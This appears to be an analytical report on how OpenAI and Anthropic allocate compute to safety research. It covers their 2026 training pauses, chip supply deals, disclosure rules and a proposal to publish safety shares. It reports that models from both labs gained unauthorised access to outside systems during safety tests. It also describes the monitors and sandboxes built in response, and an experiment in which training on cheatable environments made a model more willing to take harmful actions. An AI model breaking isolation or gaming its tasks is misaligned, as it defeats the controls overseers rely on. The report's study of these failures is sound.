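An agent that can search for a training method to reduce deception can also search for one that improves a model's mathematics. A lab would mostly have to replace the benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues review an experiment in which agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

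Cheaper inference therefore lets capability researchers make more attempts as well, and they may gain more from it because more of their goals already have a score. But safety research still gains something, so Gan's model, in which better AI does not make safety research more productive, looks too pessimistic for failures that researchers can measure.

Anthropic's papers give agent numbers only for individual experiments: nine agents in April, teams of five in August, and 12 in each of the week-long runs. The papers don't say how many agents the company runs in total or how many work on safety. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company clearly uses agents for much more than these experiments.

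The April project cost $18,000, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every 15 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A thousand projects of that size would cost $18 million, or 0.2 percent of the quarter's compute bill, but people would still have to find a thousand safety problems with scores worth improving.

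## The training pauses of 2026: chips available, work stopped

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed training that they apparently had the chips to run. Models from both companies had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during safety tests, and each company concluded that it had to improve its safeguards before training stronger models.

| Work that stopped | Dates | What the lab lacked | How it ended |
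|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Secure isolation, wider monitoring | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same, plus stronger evidence that its models behave as intended | Restarted under new requirements |
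| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Isolation that its own agents couldn't break | Resumed after repairs |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation, human review | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | Moved from November to January | Protection against theft, better alignment, staff | Still delayed in early December |

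### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, often with code and other software tools, and learns from its scores. An environment is a task with its tools and scoring program. OpenAI considered reinforcement learning especially risky because it gives a capable model tools and sometimes network access.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had to build stronger sandboxes (isolated environments for model-written code) before it could continue. It also needed network controls that would still block internet access if one part of the system failed. Its monitoring had covered internal coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning, but not every run in which a model used tools.

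In the new system, detectors examine a model's activations at every token and send suspicious cases to larger AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs four days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again on 20 September after another containment failure. This time it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

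Outsiders haven't confirmed that all the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

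More chips help with some of this work. The agents that searched for flaws needed inference compute, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. If monitored inference uses a quarter of a lab's compute, monitoring needs another 5 percent of the lab's compute, as much as Gan assumes for all safety research. A lab could count that as safety compute without doing any more research. But extra chips would only have let OpenAI run its monitoring system more widely. Its engineers still had to design the system, connect it to each kind of training and decide what should trigger an alarm.

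### Anthropic's shortage of reviewers and engineers

Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated detector. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced since then whether the remaining environments have resumed.

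Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. These are safety tests, so the pause stopped some safety work along with the training. Anthropic resumed the evaluations after asking outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may access, and monitor each run as it happens.

Human review had already become a bottleneck in the spring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one the automated system flagged. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing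 them. More chips would probably have made the bottleneck worse, because a lab that can do more reinforcement learning wants more environments, and each one adds to the reviewers' work.

Anthropic has some evidence that these faults matter. Its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, that model was more willing to take harmful actions than the original model or several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment took compute, but the researchers could run it only because monitoring and review had already identified those environments.

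Also in April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The move came before the July disclosures, although Axios reported it among the company's responses to them. Anthropic has since reassigned dozens more technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving over 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

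### The delayed training run

In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft (NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. He gave security and better alignment as the reasons and said that no incident had prompted the decision. He said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

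Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic announced the same delay twice, first to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership on safety. The dates are consistent with this account. The article also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, although a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

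Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has used the pause to set up tightly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Neither task depends on faster chips.

New hardware could still help Anthropic catch up. It expects the last of its SpaceXAI capacity in December, so it may have many more chips in January than it had in November. A 145-day run that starts 42 days late would have to take 103 days to finish on the original date, which requires about 41 percent more chips at the same utilisation. Safety teams would have six more weeks before the run but six fewer during it. If they tested the model after every tenth of its training, they would have about 10 days between checkpoints instead of two weeks.

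### What the freed chips did

Neither company appears to have said publicly how many chips the pauses freed, how it used them, or whether any went to safety research.

OpenAI said in August that its pause was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products" (OpenAI). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The pause did stop some of the safety researchers' work on Astra. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new secure environments, but did not promise extra chips.

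Anthropic's smaller internal research projects have continued. In notes to his essay, Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has said how many people it is moving to safety work, but not how much compute.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to run internally, which gives them a short lead in studying it. Capability researchers can still use the company's chips with older models.

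Both labs probably put most of the freed chips to other uses quickly, since they had other research to run and Anthropic had more customer demand than it could serve. The companies' published information doesn't show whether safety teams got any of the chips.

### What an idle month costs

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion over 120 months, an average of about $917 million a month, or almost $1.3 billion every six weeks. This figure indicates the scale of the commitment but doesn't estimate the cost of the delay, since delaying one training run would idle only some of the Amazon capacity, if any.

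Because the minimum covers the whole term, Anthropic could use less in December and more the following summer and owe nothing extra. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic pays for its multi-year capacity as that capacity becomes available, regardless of customer demand. Once the company has reserved specific chips, it can't recover the money for days they sit idle.

OpenAI hasn't published enough to calculate the cost of its pauses. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment at a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, if the September pause had left such a site completely idle for 11 days, the unused equipment would have cost about $256 million.

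### Whether large commitments make pausing harder

The argument that they do is that a lab must keep paying its bills during a pause while its next source of revenue is delayed. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use (The Indian Express, 2026), and some of them can use Claude less. If a competitor released a better model during a pause, Anthropic could lose revenue while still owing minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and hurt its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

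Losing its lead over competitors could hurt a lab more than leaving chips idle. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. According to Tech Trenches, he had written in October that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

A lab that pauses training can still use its chips. Anthropic could use them to meet more customer demand. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7, so a chip moved from training to serving customers would cover its cost even if it earned only about a seventh of the usual amount. A pause could therefore increase revenue for a few weeks. The lab could also use the chips for safety experiments that normally have to wait, such as retraining runs on 70-billion-parameter models that need thousands of chips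 for weeks.

Reassigning idle training chips works better when the lab knows about the delay in advance, as Anthropic did with its pretraining run, than when a security failure forces a sudden stop. In September, OpenAI paused internal inference along with training, so its safety researchers couldn't simply use the free chips to study the newest models. Engineers also need time to prepare a training cluster for customers, and an 11-day pause may end before they finish.

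Large commitments therefore probably discourage long pauses more than short ones. A lab can fill a few weeks with other work, but after several months its product may be older than its competitors' while its bills stay the same. Anthropic delayed a major run while it owed these minimums, so they don't make a pause impossible. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and a lab with less might have decided differently. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing the length of a pause in advance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and adds that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

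### Whether new chips can provide the security

Chip designers do offer one of the missing inputs, protection of model weights. Labs can encrypt weights on a disk and while they travel over a network, but an ordinary chip needs them in readable form to calculate with them, so someone who controls the server may be able to copy them. Confidential computing addresses this with a protected area, inside the server's main processor and its GPUs, that the server's operator can't read. The hardware decrypts the weights only inside this area, calculates with them there as ordinary numbers, and encrypts data that leaves it.

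Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, a lab can check the machine through a process called attestation. Each GPU contains a secret key installed at the factory. When the GPU starts, it records a fingerprint of its internal software and settings and signs it with that secret key. The lab's own system compares this fingerprint with the one it expects and releases the decryption key only if the two match. The main processor goes through a similar check.

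Hopper was Nvidia's first GPU generation with confidential computing, but encrypting traffic between the GPU and the main processor could slow it down. Blackwell can also encrypt traffic between GPUs, and Nvidia claims it runs at nearly the same speed with the protection on. Nvidia says Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, which is useful for frontier models because they are too large for one GPU.

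For a lab that rents its chips, confidential computing reduces the risk from a dishonest employee at the cloud company or a hacker who controls the server's management software. It does little against someone who steals the login of a lab employee with permission to read the weights. Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have flaws. Academic researchers with physical access to a server have also defeated the protections of some processors. Anthropic also runs Claude on TPUs and Trainium chips, so securing only the copies on Nvidia chips would leave a thief with other targets. The company doesn't appear to have said whether its restricted clusters use confidential computing.

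The technology would have done even less to prevent OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI needed to stop models from reaching systems they weren't supposed to reach, whereas the technology stops outsiders from reading what is inside a protected area. A model running on encrypted hardware can still send commands through any tool or network connection it has. Containing it requires sandboxes, network controls and monitoring, which engineers have to build and test whichever chips they use.

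Attestation might eventually help outsiders verify that a lab has paused training. A cluster could produce signed records of the programs it ran, and an auditor could search them for the training run that the lab had promised to delay. The auditor would also need a complete list of the lab's chips, because the lab could otherwise train the model on a cluster that kept no such records.

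## What the deals disclose and what they leave out

No lab appears to publish signed records of what its chips have run, so outsiders learn about compute deals mainly from company announcements and the filings that US securities law requires. OpenAI was privately held when it signed the deals below, and most of the definite numbers about them come from its suppliers.

### AMD's filing on OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator, OpenAI's binding commitment to buy covered only the first gigawatt, which will use MI450 chips. OpenAI can also buy through approved third parties, so a cloud company might own the chips and rent them to OpenAI.

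OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that it had received a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which depends on purchases, AMD's share price and other milestones. The filing adds the price, one cent per share, and more detailed conditions. OpenAI earns the first batch after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the whole amount only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions. The warrant expires in October 2030.

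At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. If AMD's chips cost about $35 billion per gigawatt, the industry estimate from the first section, OpenAI would get back almost half of what it paid for them. That is close to a best case for OpenAI. In the warrant's text, AMD's *Exhibit 4.1*, the two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a kind of discount for US income tax.

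AMD attached the warrant to its filing but blacked out the detailed vesting schedule and the exercise conditions. It didn't attach the purchase agreement, so readers can't look up the price of the chips, the delivery dates or the penalty for late delivery.

### SpaceX's prospectus on Anthropic

Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX on 6 May 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared that announcement with both companies' filings. Anthropic said it would get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus 1 data centre, but did not disclose the price, the length of the contract or any right to end it early.

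SpaceX disclosed terms of its computing deal with Anthropic two weeks later, when it filed to sell its own shares. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, and either party can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's headline put the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

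Elon Musk then described a much shorter deal. He wrote on 28 May that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce (CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. With 90 days' notice, the deal could therefore end after about six months, which matches Musk's description if his 180 days included the notice period. Six months at the full rate would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline amount.

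The final prospectus also gave the number of GPUs, about 325,000, which means Anthropic was paying roughly $3,850 a month for each one, or $5.30 an hour. It did not give the share used for safety research. A 5 percent share, for example, would have been about 16,000 GPUs costing $62.5 million a month. But The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the compute was mainly for serving Claude subscribers, so the real share could be close to zero. Safety teams might still have benefited if the deal freed chips elsewhere.

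By October, the filing from Anthropic, the buyer, disclosed more than SpaceX's. It gave the new terms, including a maximum of $120.5 billion and no notice before early 2027. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since June. It reported only that a "Customer B" supplied 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg later identified this customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

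The 90-day notice period matters for research because it is shorter than a large training run. If SpaceX gave notice early in a 145-day run on its chips, Anthropic would have to move the run partway through. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting claimed that the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, and nobody has reported a notice from either side (Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026)).

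### OpenAI's deals with Broadcom and Cerebras

A week after the AMD deal, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help to develop and install. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. The companies had signed a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract, and did not disclose a price. OpenAI said it wanted to use what it had learned from developing models to design the hardware, and to meet demand for AI.

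Cerebras makes chips 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200. In January 2026, OpenAI and Cerebras announced a deal for 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028, which OpenAI wanted for faster responses. The companies did not disclose the terms, but people familiar with the deal put it at more than $10 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing*, 2026).

When Cerebras filed to go public in April, it disclosed that OpenAI had lent it $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Claw Times, a small site relaying a CNBC report, puts the contract at more than $20 billion and describes an option for OpenAI to buy another 1.25 gigawatts. OpenAI also received a warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares, but it gets all of them only if it buys 2 gigawatts, the original 750 megawatts plus the entire option. These details need confirmation from the filing.

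For safety teams, faster inference would help with behavioural tests and research agents, but not with retraining.

### Eight deals compared

The table adds four deals from earlier sections. Two of the suppliers' stakes are new. Mint reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and has no voting rights. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. "Unclear" means that neither the announcements nor the coverage of the filings settles the point.

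| Deal | Binding? | Capacity | Chips | Dates | Price | Right to leave | Supplier's stake in the lab | Stated use | Safety mentioned? | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Nvidia, 2025 letter | No | At least 10 GW | Vera Rubin | From late 2026 | None fixed | Nothing binding to leave | Up to $100bn planned, later $30bn | Training and running next models | No | None |
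| OpenAI–AMD | First gigawatt only | 6 GW | MI450, then later chips | From late 2026 | Unclear | AMD for cause; OpenAI unclear | None announced; OpenAI can earn AMD shares | Large-scale AI deployment | No | None |
| OpenAI–Broadcom | Term sheet | 10 GW | OpenAI's own design | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Unclear | Unclear | None announced | Meeting demand, better hardware | No | None |
| OpenAI–Cerebras | Yes | 750 MW, option on 1.25 GW | Cerebras | 2026 to 2028 | Over $20bn | Unclear | None announced; OpenAI can earn Cerebras shares | Faster responses | No | None |
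| Anthropic–SpaceX | Until early 2027 | About 325,000 GPUs in June | Nvidia H100, H200, GB200 | May 2026 to 2029 | Up to $120.5bn | Either side, 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None announced | Mainly serving customers | None reported | None |
| Anthropic–Google | Yes | Up to 1 million TPUs, then several GW | TPU | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $114.5bn | Only after Google's breach | Investor since 2023 | Training Claude, serving customers | Yes, in October 2025 | None |
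| Anthropic–Amazon | Yes | Up to 5 GW | Mainly Trainium | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110bn | Only after Amazon's breach | At most 12%, no votes | Training, research, customers | "Responsible AI development" | None |
| Anthropic–AMD | Yes, but no fixed amount | Up to 2 GW | MI450 | From early 2027 | Over $20bn expected | Only after AMD's breach | Up to $5bn planned | Training and serving Claude | No | None |

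OpenAI's announcements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in the autumn of 2025 totaled 26 gigawatts, but documents from that time show a binding purchase of only one gigawatt. Later contracts have probably made more of that total binding. Anthropic's rows in the table have fewer gaps, mostly because it has published a prospectus.

Only Anthropic's October 2025 announcement with Google mentions alignment research, and no deal comes with a safety share.

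### Why filings describe money and not safety

US securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. For a supplier's shareholders, that means how much a customer will pay, for how long, and how easily the payments could stop. A company can black out contract terms that aren't important to investors and that it normally keeps confidential, so AMD could publish a warrant without its schedule. The supplier may not know how a lab divides its chips among teams, so in most cases only the lab could disclose what share it uses for safety research.

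A company usually doesn't have to publish the text of an ordinary business contract unless its business depends substantially on it. On 29 May 2026, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements. SpaceX's lawyers replied that the company didn't depend on them, because it could easily find other customers for the chips and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors). The exit clause that makes this capacity less dependable for Anthropic also helped SpaceX keep the contract private. That argument is harder to make now that one customer provides a third of SpaceX's revenue, although a chip shortage would still make that customer easier to replace.

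Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the exhibits include details as specific as that interest rate. Press coverage doesn't make clear whether they also include the SpaceX contracts.

Press releases leave out more than legally required disclosures do because both companies normally have to approve the wording, and either can object to a number it would rather keep private. Under AMD's warrant, AMD must consult OpenAI before making a legally required disclosure, but AMD has the final say.

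### Whether suppliers set conditions on use

In May, Musk claimed the broadest condition, that SpaceX could take its capacity back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Neither company's published description of the terms mentions it, and outsiders can't confirm whether it exists without seeing the contract.

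If the clause exists, it would add little from early 2027, when SpaceX will be able to end the deal for any reason. It could matter before then, or if it lets SpaceX cut off the chips immediately instead of after 90 days. Someone would also have to decide what counts as harm to humanity. If Musk made that decision, he would be judging a competitor to his own AI company, and he has called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). A safety condition could work better with a narrower test and an independent assessor.

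Cloud companies' standard terms generally ban illegal and some harmful uses of their services, but they don't reserve any machines for safety research.

The conditions that suppliers attach to their money reward growth. OpenAI earns AMD shares by buying more AMD chips, and Amazon releases its financing as Anthropic reaches set levels of capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. A supplier could also attach safety conditions, for example by releasing part of its financing only after an outside evaluator confirms that the lab has done certain tests. None of the eight deals is known to include such a condition.

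### What laws and safety frameworks require on compute

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report the results of their assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't require developers to disclose how they divide their compute. It also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give outside researchers more chips if the state funds it.

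New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers models based on the size of their training runs. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but has no requirement about the share of compute that goes to safety research.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to record how much compute they used to train each model and to give that figure to regulators on request. The code's safety chapter also commits them to provide appropriate resources, including compute, to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. Evaluation teams must have enough compute for long tests, parallel runs and repeats. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. A regulator could therefore ask a lab whether its evaluators had enough chips, but the code sets no minimum and doesn't require the lab to publish the amount. It also covers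 only risk management for particular models, which is one part of safety research.

The labs' own safety frameworks have used compute mainly to decide when to test models. Early versions called for new tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) grew by a set factor, which was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 11.5-fold, as in the larger training run on a gigawatt of Rubin described in the section on Nvidia, OpenAI's rule would have called for three new rounds of tests and the other two rules for one each. Such rules give safety teams more work as a lab's compute grows, but they don't guarantee those teams more chips, and none of the three frameworks appears to reserve a share of compute for safety.

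### Whether labs should publish a safety share

The best reason for labs to publish the share of their compute that they use for safety research is that outsiders could then check promises like OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. If OpenAI had published its share, employees could have objected to the shortfall within months. Regulators considering a minimum share would also know roughly where labs stand. At present, they could set a minimum that every lab already meets or that none could reach quickly.

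Publishing the share of compute that goes to safety research would probably take little work. A lab with a central scheduler already knows which job ran on which chips, so it mainly has to label each job's purpose. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety suggests that rough figures are already possible.

Labs can reasonably object that the numbers would help competitors. A lab that published both the share of its compute it uses for safety and the number of chip-hours that share represents would reveal its total compute, because anyone could divide the chip-hours by the share. Publishing a few months late would reduce the problem. SB 53 has a useful compromise for the documents it requires. Companies may remove trade secrets, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

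Disputed definitions are a bigger problem, because two honest labs with identical projects could report very different shares, and the press would probably rank them anyway. An exact percentage would look more precise than it is.

A published share could also distort the research. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 300,000 times as much compute as training a probe for deception. A lab that wanted a higher share would have a reason to choose the retraining run even if the probe were more useful. If a safety team found a way to do its experiments with a tenth of the compute, its share would fall, and the lab might appear to have cut back on safety research.

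These are good objections to publishing a single unexplained percentage, but they are much weaker against a more detailed disclosure. On balance, labs should publish the share, as long as nobody treats it as a safety score.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

The base for Anthropic's 6 percent is research compute, so the same amount would be 3 percent of total compute if research used half of the company's chips. A lab should use total compute as the base, including customer use, and measure it in a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours.

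A week is too short a period for measuring the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety. Suppose a safety team uses 20,000 of a lab's 400,000 chips for four days to retrain a model. That experiment adds almost 3 percentage points to that week's safety share, but about 0.2 points to the quarter's. It would be hard for a lab to inflate a quarterly figure by timing one experiment.

The definition should separate research from routine safety work such as monitoring, which grows with the number of customers. The lab should also list pre-release tests separately. For projects that serve both safety and capability, it should give a range that excludes them at the low end and includes them at the high end.

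It would also help if labs published how much compute their safety teams asked for and received. A 4 percent share could mean that the teams got everything they wanted or that managers refused most of their requests, as reportedly happened at OpenAI.

Outsiders would need a way to check what a lab labels as safety research. An auditor could draw 2,000 chip-hours at random from the lab's logs, look up the job that used each one and decide whether it was safety research. If the true share is 4 percent, the estimate would be within about one percentage point of it 95 percent of the time. The auditor would need a complete list of the lab's chips and confidential access to project descriptions and some of the code. Evaluators already working inside a lab could do this if their mandate allowed it. At Anthropic, the results could also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to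 have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors (Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026)).

For a lab with 400,000 chips, the whole disclosure could be as short as this invented example:

> From January to March, we used 864 million chip-hours, including customer use. Research mainly intended to improve safety used 4 percent. Projects that served both safety and capability used another 6 percent, so our safety share was between 4 and 10 percent. Tests before release used 1 percent and monitoring used 3 percent, and we count neither as research. Safety teams requested 60 million chip-hours for their own research and received 35 million. An outside auditor checked a random sample of our records and estimated the share for research mainly intended to improve safety at 3 to 5 percent.
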